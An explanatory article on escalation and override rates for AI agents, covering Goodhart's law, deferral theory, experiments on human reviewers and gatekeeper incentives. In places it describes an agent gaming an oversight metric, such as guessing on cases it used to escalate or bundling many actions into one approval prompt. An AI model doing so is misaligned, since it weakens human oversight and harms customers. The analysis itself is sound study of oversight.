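# What happens when escalation frequency becomes a target for deployed AI agents

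## Escalation and override rates, and why organisations set targets for them

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps and acts on other systems, for example by issuing refunds, editing files or sending messages. Its operator, the organisation that deploys it and sets its instructions and limits, rarely lets it decide everything. Sometimes the agent passes a decision to a person (an escalation), and sometimes a person steps in and reverses what the agent did (an override). Operators count both, and some reward or cap the counts. This gives the agent, the supplier who built it and the staff who check its work a target, and the counts may then stop measuring what they measured before.

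### The terms

An AI agent escalates when it passes a decision, question or task to a person instead of acting on its own judgement. For example, an online shop might let an agent pay refund claims of up to $100. The agent immediately refunds a customer whose $40 kettle arrived cracked. When another customer claims that a $900 laptop never came, although the courier recorded a delivery, the agent hands the claim to an employee. The escalation rate is the share of cases, conversations or tasks that an agent escalates, so 80 escalations in 1,000 claims make a rate of 8%. Customer service companies often quote the containment rate instead, which is the share of conversations that never reach a human employee, including those where the customer gives up and closes the window.

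An override happens when a person replaces or blocks a decision that a system proposed or made. For example, a supervisor at the same shop finds a refusal in the agent's log that the shop's policy does not support, and pays the customer. The override rate is the share of a system's decisions that people override, and it depends heavily on how much people check. Suppose the agent settles 920 claims by itself, and the supervisor checks 100 of them and reverses 5. The override rate is 5 in 920, or about 0.5%. If the supervisor had checked all 920 and reversed the same proportion, the rate would have been 5%, with no change in the agent.

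An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one specific action before an agent takes it. The usual example comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Before deleting a folder of old test files, the agent shows the command and waits for the programmer to approve or refuse it. A refusal is an override. Operators can measure the number of prompts per task and the share that people approve. Many prompts come from a fixed rule, such as "ask before deleting anything", rather than from the agent's assessment of the particular case, so the number of prompts may mostly reflect the settings.

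None of these definitions settles whether a given handover was a good idea. An escalation is warranted if its expected benefit, given what the agent could know at the time, outweighs the human attention it uses. An agent over-escalates when it passes up cases it should have handled itself, and under-escalates when it acts on cases that should have gone to a person. The harm an error would do and the value of the human time determine how confident an agent should be before it acts alone, and therefore which cases it should escalate.

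### Why operators watch the rates

The most obvious reason to set a target is money. If an agent handles 10,000 conversations a week, escalates 10% of them, and each escalation takes an employee twelve minutes, the operator pays for 200 hours of work. At 8% it pays for 160. But the escalation rate is only a rough guide to cost, because some escalations take much longer than others. *When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue*, a practitioner's essay that argues from an invented scenario, compares a well-prepared handover that an employee closes in thirty seconds with a muddled one that takes twenty minutes. The second costs forty times as much, though each counts as one escalation.

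Operators also want evidence that people really supervise the system. In Britain, this evidence has legal weight. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, tells organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed anything, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. Extra restrictions then apply to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, as a loan refusal can have. Parliament amended these rules in 2025, but the ICO's newer guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, still defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's audit advice, *Human review*, adds that organisations should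 log each override with the reason for it.

The third use is as an early warning, which predates AI agents. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use, for instance to score borrowers. In the version published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, FDIC (2024), every override is a sign that the model has some limitation or is not working as intended. Banks were to look into the reasons and track how the overridden decisions turned out. A high override rate was often a sign that a model needed rebuilding, as were overrides that consistently improved on the model's results. The second sign is a much better test because it depends on whether the people were right.

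In the same guidance, the FDIC cautioned that users of a model are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage, and that they concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. A loan officer on commission, for example, would have reason to contest refusals and let doubtful approvals through. That officer's overrides would be a poor sample of the model's mistakes, even before anyone set a target for the override rate.

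The banking agencies replaced this guidance in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, contains no passage on override rates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls themselves. The new text therefore gives American banks no benchmark for how often people should overrule an agent.

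### Lower or higher?

A manager who pays for reviewers' time wants fewer escalations, and so does a programmer who has to keep approving an agent's actions. A compliance officer may worry about a very low override rate, because it could mean that nobody is checking the agent's decisions. An operator that has just launched an agent may want many cases escalated until it knows where the agent fails.

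*Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment list from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It gives "override frequency" as an example of a performance indicator, under a heading about treating oversight as a safeguard and not a formality. In the introduction, however, the EDPS warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a deficient design and should not go into production until someone has fixed it. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns the reviewers and the second the system, but they rely on the same count. A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate and its reviewers are attentive, or that the system is bad and its reviewers have stopped reading.

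Both regulators describe ways to separate these cases. The EDPS suggests planting simulated anomalies among real decisions and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. The ICO offers a similar option called mystery shopping, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check whether their input is meaningful. Unlike an override rate, these tests compare reviewers' responses with a known answer.

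### Two agents with the same rate

Escalation rates have the same weakness. For example, two agents each receive 1,000 cases, of which 100 need a person. Both escalate 100 cases, a rate of 10%, but 90 of Agent A's escalations needed a person and only 10 of Agent B's did. Choosing 100 cases at random would, on average, do as well as Agent B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases escalated | 100 | 100 |
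| Escalated and needed a person | 90 | 10 |
| Escalated without need | 10 | 90 |
| Needed a person, not escalated | 10 | 90 |
| Escalation rate | 10% | 10% |

Both operators report an escalation rate of 10%, and if the cases take equally long, both pay for the same number of staff hours. But about 1% of the 900 cases Agent A kept should have gone to a person, compared with 10% for Agent B. Pan's *Defining Escalation Criteria That Actually Work in Human-AI Teams* makes the same point to practitioners, that a system that escalates 5% of its cases can be excellent or catastrophic, depending on which 5%. To tell the agents apart, somebody has to review the cases and work out which ones needed a person. The statistical measures precision and recall rely on this information.

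Suppose the operator caps the rate at 5%. Agent B escalates 50 cases at random and catches about 5 of the 100 that need a person. A perfect agent, one that always knows which cases need a person, would escalate 50 of them and still have to keep the other 50. No improvement in the agent can prevent this, because when the share of cases needing a person is larger than the permitted rate, the difference goes unescalated. If the operator instead sets a floor of 20%, the agent will escalate at least 100 cases that don't need a person.

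A 10% target suits a perfect agent only while 10% of claims need a person. In a week when a courier loses a van full of parcels, 150 claims in 1,000 may need one, and a perfect agent would have to handle 50 of those itself to meet the target. To set the right target, the operator also has to know the true share of claims that need a person, which it cannot learn from the escalation rate.

### Goodhart's law

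The general form of this worry comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Several began to steer policy by the quantity of money in the economy, which had until then moved fairly steadily with national income. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971 and ran into trouble with it. The British economist Charles Goodhart examined that experience in a 1975 paper, now usually read in its reprinted form in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). He wrote that any regularity seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The relationship between money and income had held while banks and borrowers had no reason to disturb it, but controls gave them a reason, and they could move funds into forms of money that the target left out.

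Most people know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. Strathern credited Keith Hoskin, who had written something very close to it the year before. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any of them.

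The adage does not predict that every measure fails to the same degree. For escalation rates, it helps to ask which relationship the operator is relying on. The link between escalations and staff hours is close to mechanical, and a cap will probably keep saving hours, at least until dissatisfied customers start writing in again. The link between the rate and the quality of the agent's judgement is more fragile, because the rate can change in many ways while judgement stays the same. The refund agent can guess at the claims it used to escalate. The shop can make the button for reaching an employee harder to find. A coding agent can bundle ten actions into a single approval prompt without making any of them safer. *When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue* describes how a dashboard can show a case as resolved when a vague, unhelpful answer has led the customer to drop the matter.

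Override rates are even more easily distorted by a target. The old banking rule that many overrides point to a faulty model was a statistical regularity of the kind Goodhart had in mind. It depends on reviewers overriding the model when they disagree with it. If their manager wants fewer overrides, reviewers can keep their disagreements to themselves, and the early warning is lost whether or not the model has improved.

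### Three routes from a target to behaviour

A target can first affect an agent through the model's training. Developers adjust a language model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, which can change its deference, meaning its readiness to leave a decision to a person. Penalising escalation can make the model less deferential, while penalising wrong answers much more heavily than handovers can make it more deferential. *When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue* argues that support agents drift towards escalating too much, because a bad answer draws complaints while a polite handover brings the agent no penalty. It proposes an explicit penalty for escalation. The reasoning is sensible, but the essay has no data from a real deployment, and too high a penalty would presumably make the agent guess.

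The operator's instructions and contracts are a second route, and neither requires retraining the agent. An operator can instruct the agent to escalate only as a last resort, or it can raise the agent's refund limit from $100 to $500 or switch off approval prompts for whole classes of command. Any of these changes would alter the escalation rate the same day. Contracts can also lower the rate, since a supplier whose fee depended on conversations closed without an employee would have a reason to keep conversations away from employees. Incentives may also be split within the operator, with one team responsible for the containment rate and another for the queue of escalated cases.

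Reviewers' habits can also move the override rate towards a target without any change in the agent. People who supervise automated systems are prone to what the ICO calls automation bias, where they come to rely on the system's output and stop questioning it. A target for fewer overrides rewards this habit, and a heavy caseload makes it worse. The ICO therefore wants reviewers to have the authority to overrule the system and the confidence that they won't be penalised for doing so. It adds that policies and training cannot create either without a supportive culture in the organisation. A target for more overrides is also risky because reviewers can meet it by reversing decisions that were fine.

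The evidence for these routes is uneven. Researchers can study training experimentally by training the same model under two different rewards and comparing the results, but answering test questions is quite different from working as an agent in a company. Evidence about instructions and contracts is mostly in operators' own records, and operators choose what to publish. For reviewers, there is older research on people who control access to a scarce expert or service, but it does not involve AI agents. Few studies follow the whole process, from an operator setting a target to a deployed agent behaving differently.

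## The theory of when to act and when to defer

Before language models existed, pattern recognition researchers studied when a machine should leave a decision to a person. Their programs sorted inputs into categories, and a person could look at the doubtful ones. They called this rejection, and later papers call it abstention or deferral. Their work gives a precise rule for when an escalation is worthwhile, which can be used to calculate how much a fixed escalation rate wastes. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, so it fits an agent that approves or refuses refunds better than one that writes software for several hours.

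### The cost rule

Suppose an agent would be right about a case with probability p if it acted. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of leaving the case to a person, and let a right action cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, and escalating costs c_l. Escalation is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to:

escalate if p < 1 − c_l / c_w

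The rule goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, whose best-known account of it is *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a wrong action has a loss of 10 and an escalation has a loss of 2, the agent should act only when p, its probability of being right, is above 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. At p = 0.7, acting has an expected loss of 3, so the agent should escalate. At p = 0.9, the expected loss is only 1, so it should act. If an escalation has the same loss as a wrong action, the agent should never escalate.

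Under the rule, the escalation rate is the share of cases that fall below the threshold. The rule does not set that rate, so it changes when the cases change.

The cost of an error also varies from case to case. Suppose a wrongly paid refund costs a shop the amount refunded, and an employee's review of a claim costs $8. The threshold is 1 − 8/40, or 0.8, for a $40 kettle and about 0.99 for a $900 laptop. An agent that is 95% likely to be right about each claim should settle the kettle claim itself and escalate the laptop claim.

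c_l also has to include the reviewer's mistakes. If a reviewer's time costs h and the reviewer is right with probability q, then c_l = h + (1 − q) × c_w, and the threshold becomes q − h/c_w. With h = 1, q = 0.9 and c_w = 10, c_l is 1 for the time plus 1 for the expected errors, which gives the 2 used above. If the reviewer were right only 80% of the time, c_l would rise to 3 and the threshold would drop to 0.7. An agent should therefore escalate less when its reviewers are less accurate, even if it is no better at the work.

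### When the agent's confidence is wrong

An agent can only estimate p. Suppose its estimate is always 0.1 too high. It escalates when the estimate is below 0.8, so the effective threshold on the true p falls by the same 0.1, to 0.7. The agent then keeps every case between 0.7 and 0.8, the worst of which has an expected cost of 3, compared with 2 for escalating. If the estimate is instead always 0.1 too low, the effective threshold rises to 0.9, and the agent wastes reviewers' time on cases it could have handled.

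An operator that knows about a constant bias can cancel it by moving the nominal threshold, here from 0.8 to 0.9. Uneven bias is harder to fix. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying satellite and other remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. By analogy, a refund agent that is overconfident only about missing parcels would need a higher threshold for those claims. If the agent is more confident about its mistakes than about its correct decisions, moving the threshold won't help.

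### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule needs a cost for each kind of outcome, and operators often can't supply one. Selective prediction avoids this problem by describing a system with two numbers, coverage and risk. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers, and risk as its average loss on those cases. If an agent settles 800 of 1,000 claims itself, gets 40 of those wrong, and escalates the other 200, it has 80% coverage, 5% risk, and a 20% escalation rate.

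A risk-coverage curve plots a system's risk at every level of coverage. It runs from answering everything to making no mistakes, which any system can achieve by answering nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how much a system can answer if it must guarantee zero errors. They proved that, for some simple and common kinds of classifier, there are data on which the system can't answer anything. So an operator that insists on no errors may unknowingly be asking for an escalation rate of 100%.

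*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how an operator can choose a point on the curve by setting a limit on the error rate. The method takes a trained network and a sample of labelled cases, sorts the cases by the network's confidence, and searches for the lowest cut-off at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. The network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it classified them all. With a limit of 5% it classified 96% of new images, with 2% it classified 85%, and with 1% it classified 79%. The error rate on new images stayed within the limit each time. The guarantee holds with 99.9% probability, but only while new cases come from the same source as the sample. A refund agent would lose the guarantee if, for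 example, a courier lost a van and claims for missing parcels rose sharply that week.

The method only needs the network to rank its answers correctly, with the most likely mistakes at the bottom, because the labelled sample shows how many errors lie above any cut-off. A coverage target also needs only a correct ranking. This is probably the best argument for managing an agent by its rate, because the operator doesn't need accurate probabilities or a numerical penalty for mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving system, where it is hard to say how large the penalty for handing control back to the driver should be.

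A target for coverage, the share of cases the system answers, still implies a penalty for each escalation, even if nobody has named one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three instructions: accept a fixed penalty for each rejection, keep the error rate below a limit, or keep coverage above a limit. They proved that the best strategy has the same form under all three. The system answers when its expected loss is below some threshold, rejects when it is above, and may have to choose at random when the two are equal. The implied penalty depends on which cases arrive, so it can change from week to week while the target stays the same.

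### Training to a coverage target

In the 2017 method, the operator adds a cut-off to a network that has already learned to answer everything. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), Geifman and El-Yaniv put the coverage target into training itself. Their network has one output that gives an answer and another that decides whether to give it. Training minimises:

selective risk + λ × (shortfall in coverage)²

The shortfall is the target coverage minus the actual coverage, or zero if the network already answers enough cases. The constant λ, set to 32, controls how heavily a shortfall counts. The penalty applies only when the network answers too few cases, so it acts as a cap on abstention. The formula does not weigh the harm of a mistake against the use of a person's time.

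The paper illustrates the advantage with an exam that has ten questions, one for each topic in the course, of which students may choose any five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics while Bob studies all ten, and Alice will probably get the better mark. The network likewise specialises in the cases it will answer. When it answered 80% of the images in CIFAR-10, it got 0.86% of those answers wrong, against 1.05% for an ordinary network with a confidence cut-off. The network needed a third output, trained on every image, because otherwise it would concentrate on its chosen share of the images before it had learned to recognise much.

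The exam also suggests a risk that the paper doesn't test. If the teacher later asks for eight answers, Alice will have to answer questions she hasn't fully prepared for. Similarly, an operator that trains a system to escalate 30% of cases and then cuts the limit to 20% would make it answer cases it had partly neglected in training.

The trained network missed its targets somewhat, answering 77% of new images when the target was 70% and 91% when it was 95%. Geifman and El-Yaniv fixed this by running the network on a fresh set of images and moving the cut-off until it answered the target share. That step needs no labels, so an operator can bring a system exactly to its target rate without knowing whether any of its answers were right.

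SelectiveNet shows that a rate target in the training objective can change what a network learns. But the network classifies small images and cannot make a hard case look easy or discourage a customer from asking for help.

### Learning to defer

Selective prediction accounts for the model's reliability but not for the person who receives the rejected case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on a form without pigment. A confidence rule would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

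Madras and colleagues' alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole system. For each training case, the loss is the model's if it answers and the person's if it defers. Ordinary rejection learning uses the same formula but replaces the person's loss with a constant. They proved that the two objectives are equivalent when the person does equally well on every case, so Chow's fixed penalty is a special case of learning to defer.

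Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule. Their system has a classifier, which proposes a label, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers. The system loss is the average over all cases of:

- the cost of the classifier's answer, if the rejector keeps the case
- the cost of the expert's answer, if the rejector defers

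If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the agent. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should defer to an expert who is 97% likely to be right. An agent that is only 50% likely to be right should keep the case if the expert's chance is 40%, so low confidence alone is not a reason to escalate. Charging for the expert's time makes the threshold q − h/c_w again, except that q now varies with the case.

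Training a network directly on this loss is impractical, because the loss jumps when a decision flips and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. They treat "defer" as one more label. The network spreads its probability over the ordinary labels and "defer", and the option with the most probability wins. For one training case with correct label y, the loss is:

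−log P(y) − e × log P(defer)

Here e is 1 if the expert got this case right and 0 if not. The first term is the usual classifier loss, which shrinks as the network puts more probability on the correct label. The second term applies only when the expert was right, and it shrinks as the network puts more probability on deferring. The network can therefore reduce its loss on a case the expert got wrong only by learning the answer. When both terms apply, there is a tradeoff, because probability put on deferring can't also go to the correct label.

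Minimizing the loss teaches the network to defer when the expert is more likely to be right. Take a group of similar cases where the most likely label is correct 60% of the time and the expert is right 90% of the time. The label probabilities add up to 1, and the expert's 0.9 brings the total weight to 1.9. The loss is lowest when each option gets its share of that total. The most likely label gets 0.6/1.9, or about 32%, and deferring gets 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, so the network defers, as the best rule requires. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this holds in general for a sufficiently flexible network with enough data.

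They also added a setting, α, that encourages or discourages deferral. It multiplies the first term on the cases that the expert got right. At α = 1 nothing changes, and below 1 the network has less reason to learn those cases and defers more. They meant α to be tuned for better results, and it can help a small network concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. But a developer with a rate target could instead adjust α until the network deferred at the target rate. Suppose α is 0.5 and the expert is right 60% of the time, whatever the correct label. The best label then has a weight of 0.7 times its probability, against 0.6 for deferring. The network will defer whenever its own chance of being right is below about 86%, so it will hand over cases it would get right 80% of the time to an expert who gets only 60% of them right.

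Learning to defer is also difficult in practice. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the developer has samples of the expert's decisions alongside the correct answers. An operator with a running agent mostly has human decisions on the cases the agent escalated, and it may be hard to predict from these how well people would do on the rest.

### Several experts, and what to tell them

Real operators usually have more than one person to escalate to. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) studied systems that choose among several experts, each with a cost that can depend on the case. Minimising earlier surrogate losses, including Mozannar and Sontag's, might not find a perfect division of labour even when the network was capable of one. Mao and colleagues constructed losses that fix this, under some technical conditions. Their results also cover the situation where the model is fixed and only the deferral rule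 can be trained, which is closer to the position of an operator that buys its agent from a supplier.

In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose what information to send to an expert along with the case. Each expert and each piece of information has a fee, and the system picks the combination of expert and information with the lowest expected total cost. They show that an expert who does worse unaided can become the best choice when given the right information.

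For example, suppose a mistake costs 10. A senior employee costs 1 per claim and gets 10% wrong, for an expected total of 2. A junior employee costs 0.5 and gets 20% wrong, for a total of 2.5. Fetching the courier's location record costs 0.2 and cuts the junior's errors to 8%, which lowers the junior's total to 1.5. If the record helps the senior little, the claim should go to the junior with the record attached. The cost of an escalation drops from 2 to 1.5, and the agent's threshold for acting rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Better handovers make it right to escalate more often, so an operator that improves them need not be alarmed when the escalation rate rises.

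### Escalating partway through a task

Unlike a classifier, which decides once per case, an agent can ask for help at any point. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, a mathematical problem about when to stop waiting and act. A small model works through a task step by step, and after each step a separate estimate gives the probability that its finished answer will be right. The model can continue, at a small cost per step, or hand the task to a stronger model that is right with probability q. The helper here is another model, but the costs could equally describe a person.

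At the last step, the threshold is the familiar q minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. Before that, each further step adds a cost, which favours escalating early, but also brings evidence about whether the answer will be right, which favours waiting. Shaikh proves that the best policy always has a threshold, which may rise or fall as the task goes on.

The timing of escalation can greatly change its rate. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model is right 60% of the time, the helper is right 90% of the time, and the final threshold is 0.75. A short-sighted rule, which compares escalating now with finishing the task alone, starts with a threshold of 0.83. Every task begins with an estimate of 0.60, below that threshold, so the rule hands over most tasks almost at once. It escalates 68% of tasks and gets 93.4% right. With the same models and prices, the best policy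 waits for evidence, escalates 40%, and gets 96.0% right at lower cost.

Shaikh also shows that inaccurate confidence estimates limit how well any threshold can work. When the threshold is set where acting and escalating have the same expected loss, the extra loss from inaccurate estimates is at most the loss from an error times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. The simulation included failing tasks that showed every sign of success. As their share of failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, which would have looked like an improvement to an operator watching only that rate.

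A small test on real models used 257 programming tasks and a simpler policy with a constant threshold. The small model solved 62% of the tasks alone. With escalation on 37% of tasks, the pair solved 75% and generated about as much text as the small model alone, because the policy abandoned failing attempts early. Waiting for each attempt to finish before deciding gave the same accuracy but took about 40% more text than the small model alone. The test covered only one pair of models and one set of tasks, so the savings may not carry over to others. It also found that tasks that were hard for the small model tended to be hard for the stronger one, which is a problem for the theory. The stronger model solved 81% of all tasks, but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model had failed.

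### How people perform on deferred cases

Madras and colleagues treated the human decision-maker as a fixed black box, as do most evaluations, which take people's past decisions and assume that people would decide the same way after a machine deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which can be hard to tell when the animal is a speck on the horizon. Each participant saw 80 photographs, all of which an AI system had deferred on. Participants were told that the system had deferred, shown its prediction, given both pieces of information or given neither.

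People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but did not measure effort. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall. On images the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

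The low level of all these scores may matter more than the differences between them. Volunteers who label ordinary Serengeti photographs are right about 96% of the time. The comparison is rough, because those volunteers were not the people in this study and the researchers had balanced the study's 80 images so that the AI was wrong on half. But an operator that measured its reviewers on ordinary cases and used the result as q would badly overestimate how much an escalation helps.

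Later, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI system either gave a prediction for each cause or withheld it with the message that the model "defers to you". The clinicians failed to give a needed treatment more often when the AI deferred (42% of the time) than when they had no AI (31%). Their overall accuracy was also lower when the AI deferred, at 55% against 62%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Deferring still looked better than showing a wrong prediction, which lowered accuracy to 50%.

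The results don't really contradict each other, because the AI in the Serengeti experiment withheld its whole answer, whereas the clinicians saw predictions for some causes and a gap for others. Jabbour and colleagues think that some clinicians took the gap to mean the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it didn't. The rise in missed treatments was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, though this comparison was exploratory. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their own findings would hold for other tasks. It still seems safe to conclude that q depends on how the agent hands a case over, and that every point of reviewer accuracy lost lowers the right threshold by a point.

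An operator setting a target would most like to know whether reviewers get worse as escalations become more frequent, or lose practice as they become rare, but neither experiment varied how often the AI deferred.

### When a limit on escalations makes sense

The analysis so far gives each escalation a fixed cost and assumes the operator can always buy another twelve minutes of an employee's time, but over a day or a week it often can't. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes a limit on abstentions as the natural model when nobody can put a precise cost on them and the bottleneck is how fast people can process them. Chow had already solved this version of the problem in 1957.

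The solution is to add a surcharge to each escalation, just large enough to bring the number down to what the staff can handle. Economists call such a surcharge a shadow price. It measures what one more unit of the scarce resource would be worth. If the surcharge is μ, the agent's threshold becomes:

1 − (c_l + μ) / c_w

The shadow price μ is zero when reviewers have time to spare, and Chow's original rule applies. When they are overloaded, μ rises and the threshold falls, so the agent escalates only the cases where a person helps most. The operator should hire another reviewer if that would cost less per case than μ.

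Bondi and colleagues set their AI system's deferral rule in a similar way. They looked for the most accurate combination of AI and human within a limit on human effort, and chose to defer 1% of images. They estimated that this left people about 1,000 images a month to check instead of 109,000, or at most 3 hours of work instead of 302. On past data, the combination was still more accurate than either the AI or the people alone.

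Reviewer fatigue is another reason for a limit. If reviewers become less accurate as the queue grows, each extra escalation makes errors more likely on the other cases in the queue, and μ should include that harm.

These arguments support a limit on the number of escalations rather than on their rate. Suppose the staff can review 200 cases a day. On a normal day with 1,000 cases, that is 20% of cases. On a quiet day with 500 cases, a 20% cap allows only 100 escalations and leaves half of the reviewers' time unused. On a day with 2,000 cases, it allows 400, twice what the staff can review.

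### What a fixed quota costs

Now suppose the staff have plenty of time and the operator fixes the escalation rate anyway. A wrong action carries a loss of 10 and an escalation a loss of 2, so the threshold for acting is a 0.8 probability of being right. The agent receives 1,000 cases a week. It is right about easy cases with probability 0.95 and about hard ones with probability 0.60. The expected loss from acting is 0.5 on an easy case and 4 on a hard one, so the agent should act on the easy cases and escalate the hard ones.

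In a normal week, the agent handles 800 easy cases and escalates 200 hard ones. The easy cases produce a loss of 400 and the escalations a loss of 400, for a total of 800. The best escalation rate is 20%, so the operator makes 20% the target for every week.

In a bad week, 400 of the 1,000 cases are hard. The best policy escalates all 400 at a cost of 2 each and has the agent handle the 600 easy cases at 0.5 each, for a total of 1,100. Under a 20% cap, the agent can escalate only 200 cases and has to handle the other 200 hard ones itself at 4 each, which raises the total to 1,500. In a good week, only 50 cases are hard, and the best policy costs 575. If 20% is also a minimum, the agent has to escalate 150 easy cases as well, which raises the total to 800.

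| Hard cases | Best rate | Cost at best rate | Cost at 20% | Escalation cost that would justify 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 20% | 800 | 800 | 2 (the true cost) |
| 400 | 40% | 1,100 | 1,500 | 4 |
| 50 | 5% | 575 | 800 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the escalation cost implied by Franc and colleagues' result. The true cost is 2, but a 20% rate makes sense only if an escalation costs 4 in the bad week and 0.5 in the good week. The operator has in effect discouraged escalations in the week when customers needed them most and encouraged them in the week when customers needed them less. Since the 400 hard cases are all alike, the capped agent also has to choose among them arbitrarily, so customers with identical claims get different treatment.

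The agent in this example has perfectly accurate confidence and doesn't try to game the target, so the whole loss comes from the quota. If the reviewers really could handle only 200 cases, the loss in the bad week would be 1,500 under any policy, and staffing would be at fault. The tax is a genuine shadow price only if the reviewers have no spare time.

Using only two kinds of case exaggerates the damage from a cap slightly below the best escalation rate. Suppose the agent's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. The best rate is then 50%, at a cost of 1,500 per 1,000 cases. A cap of 45% adds only 5 to that, because the 50 cases it affects are close to the threshold, where escalating and acting cost nearly the same. A cap of 25% affects five times as many cases and adds 125, or 25 times as much. The added cost grows with the square of the distance from the best rate, so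 a target close to that rate does little harm. But the best rate changes with the cases, as in the week of the lost van. An operator could instead set the costs, let the agent apply the threshold, and treat a change in the escalation rate as a reason to examine the cases.

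## Incentive models and field studies of human gatekeepers

The fixed quota in the last example caused harm even though the agent applied it honestly. People often manipulate targets for their own benefit, and economists and operations researchers have studied how they do this in call centres, hospitals and banks. In this research, a gatekeeper is a worker who sees each case first and either handles it or refers it to a specialist. American health plans spread gatekeeping among family doctors in the decades before Forrest (2003) wrote *Primary care gatekeeping and referrals*.

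### The gatekeeper model

The standard model is from *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003). A gatekeeper diagnoses each customer's problem, then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The more complex the problem is, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. Each gatekeeper has a best referral rate, given what each person's work costs.

A simple version of the calculation differs from Chow's rule in one respect, which is that a customer whose problem the gatekeeper fails to solve still goes to the specialist. Let t be the cost of an attempt, s the cost of the specialist, and m the extra harm from a failed attempt, such as the customer's wasted time. Referring at once costs s. Attempting costs t, plus s + m if the attempt fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the gatekeeper should try when:

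p > (t + m) / (s + m)

On a hypothetical support line, an attempt costs $2, a specialist costs $10 and a failed attempt costs another $10 in goodwill. An attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 12/20, or 0.6. Half the customers have easy problems and half have hard ones, and the gatekeeper solves 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones. The firm therefore wants the gatekeeper to attempt the easy problems and refer the hard ones. A tenth of the easy attempts fail and also go to a specialist, so 55% of customers end up with one.

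The firm can't order this, because only the gatekeeper knows how complex each problem is and how good he or she is at solving it. But the firm knows how many customers the gatekeeper saw and how many of them reached a specialist, and it can base a bonus on either number. Suppose a diagnosis takes five minutes, an attempt takes five more, and another customer is always waiting. The gatekeeper's hourly bonus depends on the policy as follows.

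| Gatekeeper's policy | Customers per hour | Solved per hour | Share reaching a specialist | Bonus at $2 per customer | Bonus at $4 per solved problem | Both bonuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refer everyone | 12 | 0 | 100% | $24.00 | $0 | $24.00 |
| Attempt easy problems only | 8 | 3.6 | 55% | $16.00 | $14.40 | $30.40 |
| Attempt everything | 6 | 4.2 | 30% | $12.00 | $16.80 | $28.80 |

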